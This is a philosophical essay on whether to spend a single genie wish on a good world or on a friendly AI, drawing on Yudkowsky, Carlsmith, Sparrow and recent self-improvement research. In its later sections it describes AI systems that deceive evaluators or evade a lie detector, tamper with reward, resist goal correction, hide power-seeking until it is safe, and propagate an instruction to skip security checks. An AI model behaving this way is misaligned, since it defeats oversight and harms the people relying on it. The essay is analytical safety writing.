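# Designing a Friendly AI to Fulfil a Single Wish: Unnecessary Step and Point of Failure

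## The single wish and two ways to spend it

Folk tales have long dealt with wishes that come true in the wrong way. Writers on artificial intelligence took up the theme because it is a simple model of the practical problem of describing a goal to something powerful that will then carry out the description. *AIs as Modern Genies*, for example, applies it to software agents that follow an instruction to the letter and produce a result nobody wanted. A *wish-granter*, or *genie*, here means anything that takes a description of a wanted result and brings about a world that fits it. It need not understand the person making the wish or have a mind.

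Suppose a genie grants someone one wish, and they want the world to go well. With a *direct wish*, they describe the good outcome and the genie brings it about. With an *AI wish*, they ask for a friendly AI, roughly a very capable AI that acts for people's good, and rely on it to bring about the outcome.

A genie that can produce a friendly AI can presumably also produce a good world directly, so wishing for the AI seems to add an unnecessary step, and any step can fail. But a wisher may find it easier to ask for a good judge of outcomes than to describe a good outcome. How much each consideration matters depends on the kind of genie and how it chooses among the many worlds that would fit a request.

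### One wish left

The question came up in roughly this form in September 2012 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. A member had quoted a tale from the computer game *Planescape: Torment*, in which a hag asks an old man with no memory for his third wish. He objects that he hasn't had a first or a second. She explains that he used the second to return everything to how it was before the first, which is why he remembers nothing. He wishes to know who he is, and as she grants the wish, she tells him that it was also his first.

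One commenter observed that only a fool in that position would ask for whatever they would have asked for first. Someone then applied the point to the forum's own readers, asking what you would wish for if a genie appeared and said you had one wish left, given that the gift-wrapped friendly AI had presumably not worked out. The joke is that a LessWrong reader with several wishes would already have used one on a friendly AI.

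Some of the answers tried to get around the limit of a single wish. One commenter would have asked what went wrong with the first wish, to learn what to avoid in future, or for a map of every other trapped genie in the world. Knowing what to avoid is only useful to someone who will get another wish, and the map is a way to make sure of getting one.

People who build things usually get them right by making a version, seeing what it does, and then repairing it or starting over. A person with one wish cannot work like this. The first use is the only use, so the wisher cannot test the wording beforehand. Correcting a bad result would take another wish, unless the first one included some means of correction. Even a failure that shows the wisher exactly what was wrong with the wording comes too late to help. The old man in the tale had three wishes but was hardly better off, because undoing the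 first also erased his memory of what it had done, and he made the third knowing no more than when he started.

Declining to wish does not avoid the difficulty. One commenter proposed asking that the wish have no effect beyond its own utterance. The reply was that the wisher and everyone they love would very probably die over the next 70 years, and the human species some time after that, because this is what happens when nobody intervenes. "No effect" also has to be measured against a default, and the genie would have to share the wisher's idea of that default.

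Requests that sound harmless also ran into trouble. Someone suggested immortality for all humans. A genie that pursued this by reducing the number of dying humans could sterilise the species, or kill everyone at once so that there were no deaths afterwards. Someone else wanted the genie to maximise their utility. But the genie would first have to know what the wisher's utility is, and one with a crude idea of it might just pump chemicals into the wisher's head. Both "utility" and "friendly AI" have more exact meanings than the thread gave them, and the choice between the two routes depends on those meanings.

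### What "friendly" and "utility" mean

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length treatment from the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI advanced enough to plan in the real world. The definition concerns behaviour and does not require a particular design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. Because it also covers AIs far above the human level, Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that depends on the AI being slow-witted or misinformed. Such a solution might work for a while, but it would fail once the AI improved.

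The friendly action depends partly on facts that the designer may not know. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two political factions both want fewer traffic accidents but fight over which side of the road is safer to drive on. A perfectly friendly traffic controller would send cars to the safer side, whatever its programmers believed. So nobody should have to tell a friendly AI what to do in every situation. Yudkowsky went further and imagined a "truly perfect" version that would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

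Much of the appeal of the AI wish comes from this picture, in which the wisher's mistakes about what is good need not be final. But Yudkowsky offered it as a picture of perfection, before any discussion of tradeoffs. The document's short summary of friendliness speaks of eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and Yudkowsky added that these words would make sense to fellow humans but not to an AI in its infancy. A wisher has the same problem, because other people can recognise what the phrase means, while a genie may have only the words to go on.

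By 2012 it was common to define friendliness through an AI's goals. According to Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Yudkowsky's organisation reasoned that a vastly intelligent AI will probably have a utility function and will reshape the world to score as highly on it as possible, and that humans will be unable to stop it. On this view, the outcome depends on whether the function is "reasonably harmonious with what humans want", and the AI is friendly if it is. The two definitions are compatible enough to combine here. A friendly AI is a very capable AI whose goals and actions are good for people by their own considered standards.

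A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Take three outcomes:

- People everywhere live long, healthy lives that they are free to direct: 100.
- The world goes on much as it is today: 40.
- Humanity dies out: 0.

The numbers determine both how the outcomes rank and which gambles are worth taking. A gamble is normally valued by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding the results. An even chance of the best outcome or extinction is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. That is more than 40, so anything that maximises this function will give up the present world for the gamble. If the 40 were 60, the three outcomes would rank the same, but the gamble would be a bad bet. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers affect decisions, so doubling all three or adding ten to each would change nothing. Someone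 who wrote 40 but meant 60 would have ranked the outcomes correctly and still caused the maximiser to accept an even chance of extinction.

A complete utility function covers every possible outcome, including those the wisher never pictured. An ordinary wish in words covers far less. "Let nobody die of disease" amounts to a utility function that assigns 1 to any world where the sentence is true and 0 to the rest, so it treats all the worlds scoring 1 as equally good. A utility function and a wish in words are both *specifications*, or descriptions of what counts as success. A genie has to work from some specification unless it already has a better guide than the wisher's words.

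### Three kinds of genie

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky divides genies into three kinds: those to whom one can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for" (safe), those for which no wish is safe (unsafe), and those without much power or intelligence (weak). A safe genie has to share all of the wisher's standards of judgement, because otherwise it may reach the stated goal by a route the wisher would never have accepted. But a genie that shares all those standards hardly needs instructions, and Yudkowsky concludes that with a safe genie "wishing is superfluous".

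The essay describes one unsafe genie in detail and leaves the rest of the classification mostly to the reader's intuition, which leaves open whether a genie could fall between safe and unsafe. One candidate is a genie that knows nothing of what people want but reliably delivers whatever they describe carefully enough. Yudkowsky argues that no description short of an entire human morality is careful enough, and supports this with the story of a mother trapped in a burning building. A genie that adopts the moral code of a randomly chosen living person before it acts is harder to classify. The wisher might well dislike parts of the resulting world, but most people's moral codes forbid exterminating everyone. Since this genie is much safer than one with no moral code at all, "safe" and "unsafe" are better read as the ends of a scale.

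A friendly AI is, in effect, a safe genie, so someone who already has a safe genie has no reason to wish for another. A weak genie could supply neither a friendly AI nor a much better world. The choice between a direct wish and an AI wish therefore matters only when the genie is very powerful and does not fully share the wisher's standards.

### How the Outcome Pump works

Yudkowsky's unsafe genie is the *Outcome Pump*, an imaginary device with no mind. It contains a tiny time machine connected to sensors. The user specifies an outcome that the sensors can detect, and the machine resets time unless that outcome occurs. Someone who sets the pump to accept only heads and then flips a coin will see heads. They will not remember any failed flips, because in the story's physics a future that contains a reset is inconsistent and so never happens.

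The user can also make graded requests by assigning each outcome its own *reset probability*, the chance that the time machine resets if that outcome occurs. The rule that assigns these probabilities is the *future function*. Yudkowsky's example is a coin with a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails. In any single run, the probability that the coin lands tails and the pump does not reset is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the corresponding probability for heads is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The other half of the time, the pump resets and the flip happens again. The odds that the user finally sees tails are therefore 99 to 1, up from 1 to 1.

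The same calculation works for any set of outcomes:

chance of ending up with an outcome ∝ its ordinary probability × (1 − its reset probability)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The pump works only by discarding some of the futures that were already possible, and the laws of physics hold in all those it keeps.

If a request is too unlikely, the time machine will break down before the outcome occurs. Suppose the hardware has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during any given run, and the user asks for something with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. A broken machine cannot reset time, so a future in which it breaks is kept, just like one in which the request comes true. Because the breakdown is a thousand times more likely than the requested outcome, the user will almost certainly get a breakdown instead.

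Asking for as much as possible of something makes the pump reach its limit sooner. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that spits out money, with a reset probability of 99.999999% if it produces $10 and 99.99999% if it produces $100. The $10 future then escapes a reset once in a hundred million runs and the $100 future once in ten million, which multiplies the odds of $100 over $10 by ten. Because both chances are so small, larger sums can be given higher ones, and the user does not have to know the highest sum attainable. But every future in the range almost always resets. With the failure rate just assumed, the pump would probably break before it let $100 through, even if the machine were certain to produce that sum.

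There is also an Emergency Regret Button on the side. Every future function automatically assigns a reset probability of nearly 1 to futures in which the user presses it. The button filters out only those futures, so one in which the user is dead or cannot reach the button in time gets through as easily as one in which the user is satisfied. It therefore does not reliably provide the means of correction that a single wish otherwise lacks. In Yudkowsky's story, a falling beam kills the wisher before they can press it.

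### The likeliest world or the highest-scoring one

Many possible worlds would satisfy almost any request, so a genie needs a rule for choosing among them. A *likeliest-world* genie brings about the one that was most probable to begin with. A *highest-scoring* genie brings about whichever possible world scores highest under the specification, however improbable it was. The Outcome Pump can approximate either, depending on its settings.

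Suppose a user wants money by the end of the year, and there are only three ways to get it. Back pay of $1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10, and an inheritance of $50,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A bank error that puts $10 million in the user's account and leads to a court case has a probability of 1 in 100 million. The user sets the pump so that it always resets if no money comes, and otherwise is less likely to reset the larger the sum. The table gives the result for three such settings, ignoring breakdowns.

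| Outcome | Chance of escape grows with the sum | With its square | With its cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pay, $1,000 | 67% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| Inheritance, $50,000 | 33% | 69% | 1% |
| Bank error, $10 million | under 0.1% | 28% | 99% |

The user prefers more money to less in every column, and only the steepness of that preference differs. The pump mostly delivers what would have happened anyway at the gentlest setting, but at the steepest it delivers the bank error nearly every time, even though that outcome was originally ten million times less likely than the back pay.

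A likeliest-world genie is much safer than a highest-scoring one for small requests. It stays close to the ordinary course of events, so most of what the wisher took for granted and never mentioned will still hold. Someone who asks it for $1,000 by the end of the year gets their back pay. But this protection weakens as the request becomes less probable. If the same person asks for $10 million by midnight, no ordinary evening would produce the money, and the most likely way to get it may well be a bank error or a theft. A highest-scoring genie can go to such extremes even when a modest result is easily available, because nothing in its rule favours ordinary outcomes.

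A wish for the whole world to go well is far from the safe end of this range. Someone who thought that outcome likely would have little reason to use their only wish on it. The less likely the outcome is, the stranger the worlds that fulfil the wish, and even a genie that picks the most likely of those worlds has to choose among them.

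## Why the AI may be an unnecessary step

A wisher who asks for a friendly AI has to say which AIs are friendly, and what makes an AI friendly is the kind of world it tries to bring about. If describing the right AI takes everything that describing the right world would take, then leaving the AI to work out later which worlds are good doesn't spare the wisher any work.

### The argument in four premises

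Let *U* be a utility function that captures what the wisher wants. The case against the AI wish then runs as follows.

1. A wish for an AI that maximises *U* must either contain *U* or point to it. Otherwise the genie cannot tell that AI from one that maximises something else.
2. The wisher can put the same *U*, or the same pointer, into a wish for a world that scores high on *U*.
3. A genie that can make an AI powerful enough to bring about such a world can also bring about the world itself.
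4. The AI wish succeeds only if the genie makes the AI as described and the AI then does its work. The direct wish depends on neither.

The AI clause therefore adds conditions without removing any. This argument applies whether the wisher has written *U* out or has only given a pointer to it, such as "whatever I would want if I thought about it for long enough". A pointer names the thing that determines what is good and leaves the details to it.

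The conclusion is only that the direct wish has fewer ways to fail, not that it is safe. A wisher who gets *U* badly wrong will have a problem on either route, but the AI route can fail even when *U* is right. How often that would happen depends on how likely each extra condition is to fail.

The AI wish can even require more of *U* to be right. A highest-scoring genie only needs *U* to identify the best outcome, but an AI has to choose between plans that may fail, so it also needs the gaps between the scores to be right. For example, the earlier wisher scored the present world 40 but meant 60. A genie that can produce a flourishing world will do so despite this mistake, but the mistake would lead an AI to gamble the present world on an even chance of extinction.

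The AI may be unnecessary even if it can learn. It could study people for years and revise its first idea of a good world, whereas a direct wish is final, but it would need a standard for what counts as an improvement. It could move towards what people would want on reflection, or towards whatever makes them easiest to satisfy, so the wish has to ask for the right kind of revision. Wording that does so also describes the world that people would settle on after the same years of study.

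### A genie that already shares the wisher's values

A friendly AI would only duplicate a safe genie. If building an AI were the best way to improve the world, a safe genie would build one without being asked. If another way were better, a genie that took the wish for an AI literally would do worse than one that ignored it.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay on wishes questioned whether a safe genie must hold the wisher's values. One argued that it only has to want to give people what they would give themselves if they had its powers, much as a traveller can follow local customs without believing in them. Another answered that people do not reliably give themselves safe things. This disagreement affects how many genies count as safe, but not which wish to make, because a genie that acts on the wisher's values without holding them can apply them as readily to a wish for a good world as to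 one for a good AI.

One commenter asked a more worrying question: would even a genie that shared all of someone's criteria be safe? People developed their criteria while choosing from a limited range of options. The commenter's example was tastiness, which was a fair guide to healthy food until manufacturers could search a much larger range of products for whatever tasted best. A genie would search a larger range still, and might find a world that meets every criterion but lacks something valuable that had always come with meeting them. Someone replied by asking in what sense a thing can be valuable if no human criterion covers it, and the commenter conceded that the worry might be ill-formed. If it is sound, it counts against both wishes, because a friendly AI powerful enough to remake the world would apply the same criteria to a similarly large range of options.

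### A genie that has to be told

An unsafe genie does not know what "friendly" means. The first comment under the essay asked whether one could safely wish for an unsafe genie to behave like a safe one. Someone replied, "If you can rigorously define Safety, you've already solved the Safety Problem", and added that this was no shortcut.

The Outcome Pump shows what such a definition would have to do. It takes no requests in English, so the user would have to connect it to something that detects friendly AIs. Suppose the user writes a long examination on how an AI should treat people and sets the pump to reset time unless a computer passes. The pump will keep any future in which the sensors register a pass, even if the computer holds only a lucky set of answers, the AI answers well but plans to act differently, or a sensor is faulty. To exclude all of these futures, the user needs a test that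 only a friendly AI can pass. That test has to separate good conduct from bad in situations the user never thought of, which is what made the direct wish hard.

A wish that refers to the wisher's own values can be granted by changing those values. One commenter suggested "I wish for a genie that shares all my judgment criteria" as probably the only safe wish. Someone replied that the genie could pick any other genie and alter the wisher's criteria to match. Someone else thought it would be more efficient to kill the wisher and hand over an inanimate object, since neither would then have any criteria. The flaw comes from referring to the wisher's values, so a direct wish for "a world I would approve of" has it too, and adding the AI doesn't fix it.

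Another reader of the essay proposed asking for a genie with the wisher's goals and prior probabilities (the beliefs someone holds before seeing any evidence). One commenter objected that they would not choose an all-powerful but equally ignorant version of themselves. Someone replied in agreement that the wisher and an unsafe genie together already amount to a genie with the wisher's beliefs, since the wisher supplies the goals and beliefs and the genie supplies the power. An AI could add better knowledge of what would satisfy the goals. To get that, the wisher still has to convey the goals, and can then ask for whatever someone with those goals and better knowledge would choose.

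We may not need the whole of *U*. *Chaining the evil genie*, an essay arguing that some AI safety problems are easier than they look, points out that subjugating humanity would only be a means to an AI's actual goal, so the AI won't do it if the penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose an AI can score 100 by doing its job lawfully and 130 by seizing control first. A penalty of 50 for seizing control lowers the 130 to 80, so the lawful plan scores higher, even though nobody has written out a complete morality. On this view, loopholes only have to be hard enough to use that the AI prefers another plan, and we might survive even a bad one, such as the AI fleeing to another galaxy.

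This is a serious point against the claim that only an entire human morality is enough. It matters less to the choice between the two wishes, because a list of penalties is itself a rough utility function. The wisher can attach the same penalties to a direct wish by giving a lower score to any course of events in which somebody seizes control.

The one difference is that an AI of limited ability may give up on a loophole that is hard to use, whereas a highest-scoring genie ignores difficulty and will use the loophole if doing so raises the score. This does not make a rough specification safer to give to an AI, because the genie has to make the AI first and will choose whichever AI scores highest under the wording of the wish, loopholes included. The wording must therefore withstand the genie's full power whether or not the wish asks for an AI.

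The result does not change much if the genie is only partly safe. A genie that adopts a random living person's moral code before acting would use that code to decide what a friendly AI is, just as it would use it to decide what a good world is, so the wisher risks getting a bad moral code whether they wish for the AI or for a good world.

### A genie that is too weak

The third premise is that a genie able to make the AI can also make the world. This may not be true of a weak genie, because an AI is small compared with a world. The weakest genies can make neither, but a stronger one might be able to rearrange the contents of one building and nothing outside it. If that is enough to make a friendly AI, the AI can do work that the genie cannot, so it is not an unnecessary step.

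Yudkowsky described a related case in reply to a reader who suggested that engineers would make Outcome Pumps safe in the ordinary course of developing them. He said that a powerful enough pump could produce a more powerful one, which could do the same. A user who wants something beyond the first pump's limit therefore has a reason to ask for the second, but still has to say what they want from it. Yudkowsky warned that methods that seemed to work on a device weaker than its user would not carry over to a stronger one.

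Whether wishing for an AI first helps depends on what limits the genie. An AI would not help in the same way with a pump whose only limit was how improbable an outcome it could produce. Every future in which a friendly AI appears and succeeds is also one in which the world goes well, so a good world is at least as likely as a good world reached through a friendly AI. However, the pump might have to run longer to confirm that the world had gone well, which would give it more time to break down.

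### "Friendly AI" is a short phrase

The AI wish is short, which may seem to count against the first premise. "A friendly AI" is three words, while a full description of a good world might fill many volumes. Someone with one wish and a few minutes to make it would surely prefer the shorter wish.

Instructions like "do what I mean" are short because the person reading them already knows a good deal. A commenter on the essay illustrated the point with someone who tells an AI to do what they mean. The AI replies that it has been programmed to run a procedure called doWhatYouMean, "which doesn't actually do what you mean". A procedure does what its code specifies, whatever its name, so calling it doWhatYouMean doesn't save anyone the work of writing that code.

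There are therefore two possibilities. If the genie does not know what makes an AI friendly, the short phrase fails and the wisher has to supply the long version. If it does know, the wisher can ask for "a world that a friendly AI would bring about". This is longer than the AI wish by a handful of words, however much the genie needs to know in order to understand it:

length of the direct wish ≤ length of the AI wish + *c*

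Here *c* is the length of the added words, which doesn't depend on how long the definition of "friendly" is. Different friendly AIs might bring about different worlds, but this isn't a reason to avoid the direct wording, because someone making the AI wish would have accepted any of those AIs, and so presumably any of those worlds.

Yudkowsky wrote in a 2024 comment that the needed information about human values is probably more than a hundred bits and less than a billion. He used 13,333 bits as an example, where each bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. These bits have to get into whatever steers the outcome, and he left open how hard that would be. Perhaps people could just type in 13,333 answers. Half a dozen extra words make little difference compared with that amount of information.

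In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett argued against Yudkowsky that the complexity of human values matters less if somebody has already built a function that captures them. He imagined a transparent function that takes a state of the world and reliably returns a number for how good it is. A designer could then refer to that function, which would be simple even if the function were complex. Yudkowsky replied that this would not reduce how much has to get into the AI, and that nobody knows how to make an AI aim at a given function.

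Another participant compared the dispute to growing meat from cells that need about 500 particular gene variants. A computer file that scores genomes gives the biologist a short name for the target, but that name is no help if the biologist has no way to edit the variants into the cells.

Barnett's function suits the direct wish particularly well, whether he or Yudkowsky is right about AI. It takes worlds as its input, so a genie that can use it can compare worlds immediately. To use it for the AI wish, the genie must also find an AI that aims at the function's output and will keep doing so. Yudkowsky's doubt about making an AI aim at anything therefore applies only to the AI wish.

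A genie might understand what "a world that a friendly AI would bring about" means without being able to work out which world that is. Even to grant the AI wish, though, it would need some way to recognise a friendly AI. If it works out what each AI would do and whether the results are good, it has already identified good worlds. If it inspects the AI's goals and finds *U* among them, it can use *U* to score worlds. It may still be unable to find or produce a world that scores well, in which case it is a weak genie.

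### Wishing for a hammer

This argument may seem to imply that nobody should ever wish for a tool. Someone who wants a hammer, for example, could wish instead for what they meant to build with it. But people often have good reason to want tools, so an argument that ruled them all out would be a bad one.

It is reasonable to call some tools an unnecessary step. Someone who wants a picture on the wall, and has a genie that could put it there, gains nothing by asking for a hammer and risks an injury using it. But someone moving into a new house may want a toolbox because they do not yet know what will need fixing. They can describe the toolbox without describing any of the repairs, then decide on each repair separately and undo mistakes, such as a crooked nail.

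The first premise is false for the toolbox, because a hammer can be described without stating its owner's goals. It is true for a friendly AI, because being good for people is part of the description. So the argument applies only to tools that the wisher cannot specify without specifying their purpose. An AI that merely followed its owner's instructions would be closer to the toolbox, and it would have obvious uses for someone with a single wish because it could take many instructions. But it would not be a friendly AI, and its owner would still have to tell it what a good world is, just as the wisher would have to tell the genie.

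People can also want a tool for its own sake. Someone who enjoys carpentry, for example, may prefer the tools to the finished furniture. The carpentry is then part of the outcome, and a direct wish can include it. Similarly, a wish for a good world does not exclude a friendly AI. If the best worlds contain one, those worlds will score highly on *U*, and the genie can supply the AI as part of the world it creates.

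In practice, people often build AI systems to do work they could not do themselves, which looks like a successful use of the detour. A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post about handing AI safety work over to AI systems, writes that someone who can check whether a problem has been solved can, to some extent, train an AI to solve it. The commenter then imagines the grantmaker Open Philanthropy running essay contests on what it is getting wrong about AI risk, with judges who always give the prize to an essay saying the risk is even smaller than they thought. An AI trained on these verdicts would learn to please the judges, and the commenter sees no obvious way to get from there to an AI with better views than theirs.

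When people train an AI, they provide a way to check its results, and the AI provides the ability to produce results that pass. This is useful when people lack that ability. A powerful genie already has it, so the wisher lacks only the check, which they would still have to provide if they wished for a friendly AI.

### When the argument holds

The AI is an unnecessary step if, for any wording that would get a friendly AI from the genie, another wording, at most slightly longer, would get a world at least as good as the one the AI would have made. Reusing *U* meets this condition if the genie can apply *U* to worlds as well as to AIs, and is at least as able as the AI to bring about worlds that score well.

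The condition fails if the genie is strong enough to make the AI but not to do its work. It also fails if the wisher can pick out the right AI by a feature that is unrelated to what is good and doesn't help pick out a world. Someone might know that a particular machine in a locked laboratory is friendly, because people they trust built and tested it. They could then ask for "the AI in that room", and the genie would not need to know what friendliness is. The wish can be this short because other people have already done the specifying. The wisher could still try asking for the world that this AI would bring about, but a genie that fetches objects without understanding them could not grant that.

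## Where the detour through an AI can fail

When a genie grants an AI wish, the good world does not exist yet. The AI still has to produce it, and more can go wrong in the meantime. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, listed what a friendly AI requires:

1. A way to keep a well-specified goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself. Yudkowsky thought this relatively straightforward in theory.
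2. Something good for the AI to do, which was of middling difficulty.
3. A framework for the goal that does not automatically wipe out the human species. This was "the hard part".

The second requirement also applies to a direct wish, because the wisher has to describe something good either way. The first requirement and much of the third arise only because there is an AI with its own goals. Yudkowsky wrote the list for programmers, but the requirements still apply when a genie does the programming. A genie working only from the wisher's words will meet them only as far as those words specify.

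### An AI that only passes the test

Whatever the genie uses to recognise a friendly AI is in effect a test. The examination imagined earlier for the Outcome Pump could let through an AI that answered well but planned to act differently. How often the pump delivers an unfriendly AI depends on how rare friendly ones are. As an invented example, suppose a million different AIs are equally likely to appear and only one is friendly. The test always passes the friendly one and wrongly passes one in a thousand of the others, so about a thousand unfriendly AIs also pass. A pump that keeps any future in which an AI passes will deliver the friendly one about once in a thousand wishes, even though the test judges 99.9% of AIs correctly. To be 90% sure of getting a friendly AI, the wisher would need a test that wrongly passes no more than one in nine million unfriendly AIs.

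A highest-scoring genie makes this worse, because the AI with the best score may well be one that exploits a flaw in the scoring. AI researchers have seen milder versions of the problem. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI systems that change how they improve themselves. In one experiment it describes, a system's skills and the evaluator that judged them developed together. Once the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, almost everything passed one of the evaluator's measures. In another experiment, training a model against a lie detector sometimes produced a model that could evade it.

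A longer test may not help much. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that an AI with the wrong long-term goals may have good reason to behave well long after deployment, because an open grab for power is not yet worth the risk of getting caught. Its behaviour might change only when its circumstances did, and by then the wisher would already have used the wish.

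The best test would examine the outcome the AI was eventually going to bring about. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at that outcome and answer yes or no. Even this person might get it wrong, because a good future could horrify someone from the present. Many Americans of 1800, including some who opposed slavery, would have been appalled by the America of 2000. A powerful genie that could show the judge the final outcome could also presumably deliver it without the AI.

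### An AI with a slightly different goal

The wisher could skip the test of behaviour and ask for an AI whose goal is to maximise *U*. But an AI's goal can be close to *U* without being *U*. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI's goal depends on a reward button that people press when the AI pleases them. The AI might fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers that represent its total reward. Another AI, trained to make humans smile, might acquire a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy just as well.

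A direct wish for smiling humans could also produce a horrible world, one where people cannot stop smiling. But that world would at least have people in it, because the genie applies the description to the world itself. With an AI, the description only helps to produce or select the machine, which then acts on whatever goal it actually has.

"An AI that maximises *U*" could describe a machine that works to make the world score highly on *U*, or one that works to raise the number its own *U*-calculator outputs, which it can do most easily by tampering with the calculator. The two might behave identically until tampering became possible. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that would not misbehave on any physically possible input from one that does not misbehave on the inputs it will actually receive. The second kind is enough for the wisher, but nobody knows what inputs an AI will receive over the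 whole future, so the safe choice is to ask for the first.

A wrong goal is also different from a mistake. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and fails because it misjudges a share price. Its goal is fine, and its owner can hope that it will learn. An AI with the wrong goal may be entirely competent, and so may resist correction. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, says that preventing changes to its goal would help an agent achieve almost any goal. A small mismatch at the start is therefore likely to last.

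### Goals that change along the way

The same tendency ought to protect a friendly AI's good goals, but an AI can want to keep its goals without knowing how. To remake the world, it will probably have to become much more capable than it was when the genie delivered it, by rewriting itself or building a successor. It must then decide, as the wisher had to, whether to trust a mind that is more capable than its own and whose behaviour it cannot predict in detail.

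Carlsmith treats the alignment of the systems an AI builds as a separate problem from the alignment of the AI itself. If system A builds system B, and B is misaligned for reasons other than a flaw in A's goals, that does not count against A's alignment. So a genie might grant the wish for a friendly AI perfectly, and the wisher might still end up with an unfriendly one a few months later because the first AI built it.

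Researchers say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it, and whose successor has it too, will never make a change that removes it. *Seeking Collaborators*, a proposal for research on such properties, describes the broader question as when one intelligence can trust another. Agents that rely on proof face a mathematical difficulty that LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI acts only on what it can prove, and wants to build a successor that reasons from the same axioms. To trust the successor, it would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system of this kind can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" only if it can already prove S. If it could do so for every statement, it could prove that 0 = 1. The AI can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

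This obstacle is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2004 remark that the theory was relatively straightforward, and by 2013 Yudkowsky was co-writing work on the problem. The obstacle is not fatal, because an AI could accept strong evidence instead of proof, as engineers do, and take a small risk with each successor. But these risks add up. If each successor had, say, a 0.99 probability of keeping the goals, the probability that the goals are still intact would be about 0.90 after ten successors and 0.37 after a hundred. An AI could avoid the risk by never changing itself, but it might then be too weak for the job.

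In existing systems, a flaw can pass from one version to the next. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system that rewrites both the program that does its tasks and the procedure it uses to improve that program. Researchers planted tasks with untrustworthy security certificates in its benchmark. In response, the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

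Pu and colleagues conclude that any guarantee about a self-improving system must be rechecked after the system changes how it improves itself. It is still unknown whether goals last through long sequences of revisions. The experiments they compare are short, with 15 self-edits in one system and 100 search iterations in another. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a Goal Drift Index, which looks for changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of a system's output. On three types of task, the method limited drift while the quality of the work improved. How well the index would withstand deliberate attempts to fool it remains to be studied, and a friendly AI would need to know this before relying on it to check a more capable successor.

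### Too weak, too late or stopped

An AI can be friendly, and stay friendly, without achieving much, so the wisher has to specify how capable it should be. A likeliest-world genie will tend to pick the most probable AI that fits the wording, which is probably one that barely qualifies.

The AI may also have rivals. Yudkowsky assumed that the builders of a friendly AI would have to finish before anyone else "throws something together" that could improve itself but had no good goal. Careless builders have an easier job because they can try one design after another until something works, without understanding why. Faster computers help them do this but, in Yudkowsky's view, don't help anyone make an AI friendly. An AI supplied by a genie doesn't have to be built, but it still needs time to act, and other people's AIs may be improving too.

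A friendly AI may also be at a disadvantage because it is friendly. Carlsmith notes that safer methods can require more resources or reduce capability, which puts cautious developers behind less cautious ones. The AI itself is at a similar disadvantage if it will not steal computing power or deceive officials but its rivals will.

People might also stop the AI. Carlsmith expects that frightening failures by AI systems could lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps large-scale bans. These would target misaligned systems, but a friendly AI that suddenly appeared with enormous abilities would look much the same from outside, and the wisher's only evidence that it was friendly would be that it came from a genie. A friendly AI might even accept a decision to shut it down, since it is supposed to take people's wishes seriously. This is one of the milder failures, because it wastes the wish but leaves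 the world no worse off.

The wisher can try to rule out all these failures by asking for an AI that stays friendly, has only friendly successors, and finishes its work in time despite any opposition. But these conditions are about what happens after the AI exists, so the wisher is now wishing directly for a good world with an AI in it.

### A friendly master

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would have lost their freedom even if the AI did everything it was meant to do. The argument uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. For example, a pet with a kind owner may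 roam the house freely, but only as long as the owner allows it.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator even if it interfered only for people's good, and even if it first asked them what they wanted. Consultation makes power compatible with freedom only if people can check that power when they are not convinced, as a last resort by overthrowing the government, and they could not overthrow a superintelligence.

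Sparrow accepts that people might stay free if the AI were designed so that it could never want to act against them. But he doubts that anyone could impose such limits, and warns that an AI with locked-in motives might have an idea of people's interests that came to differ from their own. This is a problem for the wisher, because locking the AI's goals is also the natural way to stop them from drifting.

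Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would show that nobody should want even a perfectly good God to exist, because God could also interfere at will and nobody could do anything about it. Some people will accept that conclusion. Luck's other argument does not depend on views about God. Luck imagines that humanity, made rich and decadent by technologies developed with an AI's help, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its comforts. An AI that could never act against human interests would not prevent this, but one that could might. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly better, and concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for someone to interfere for the right reasons.

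This is a good argument against treating freedom from domination as more important than everything else, but people would still lose that freedom, and Luck does not claim otherwise. Luck is also not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power, and it would be hard for people to tell whether it was. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that the usual remedy for domination is to reform an institution, for example by changing its mandate or replacing its officials. With a superintelligent authority, the domination comes from the gap in ability, so there is no obvious institution to reform. A legal right to overrule the authority would mean little if nobody could exercise it.

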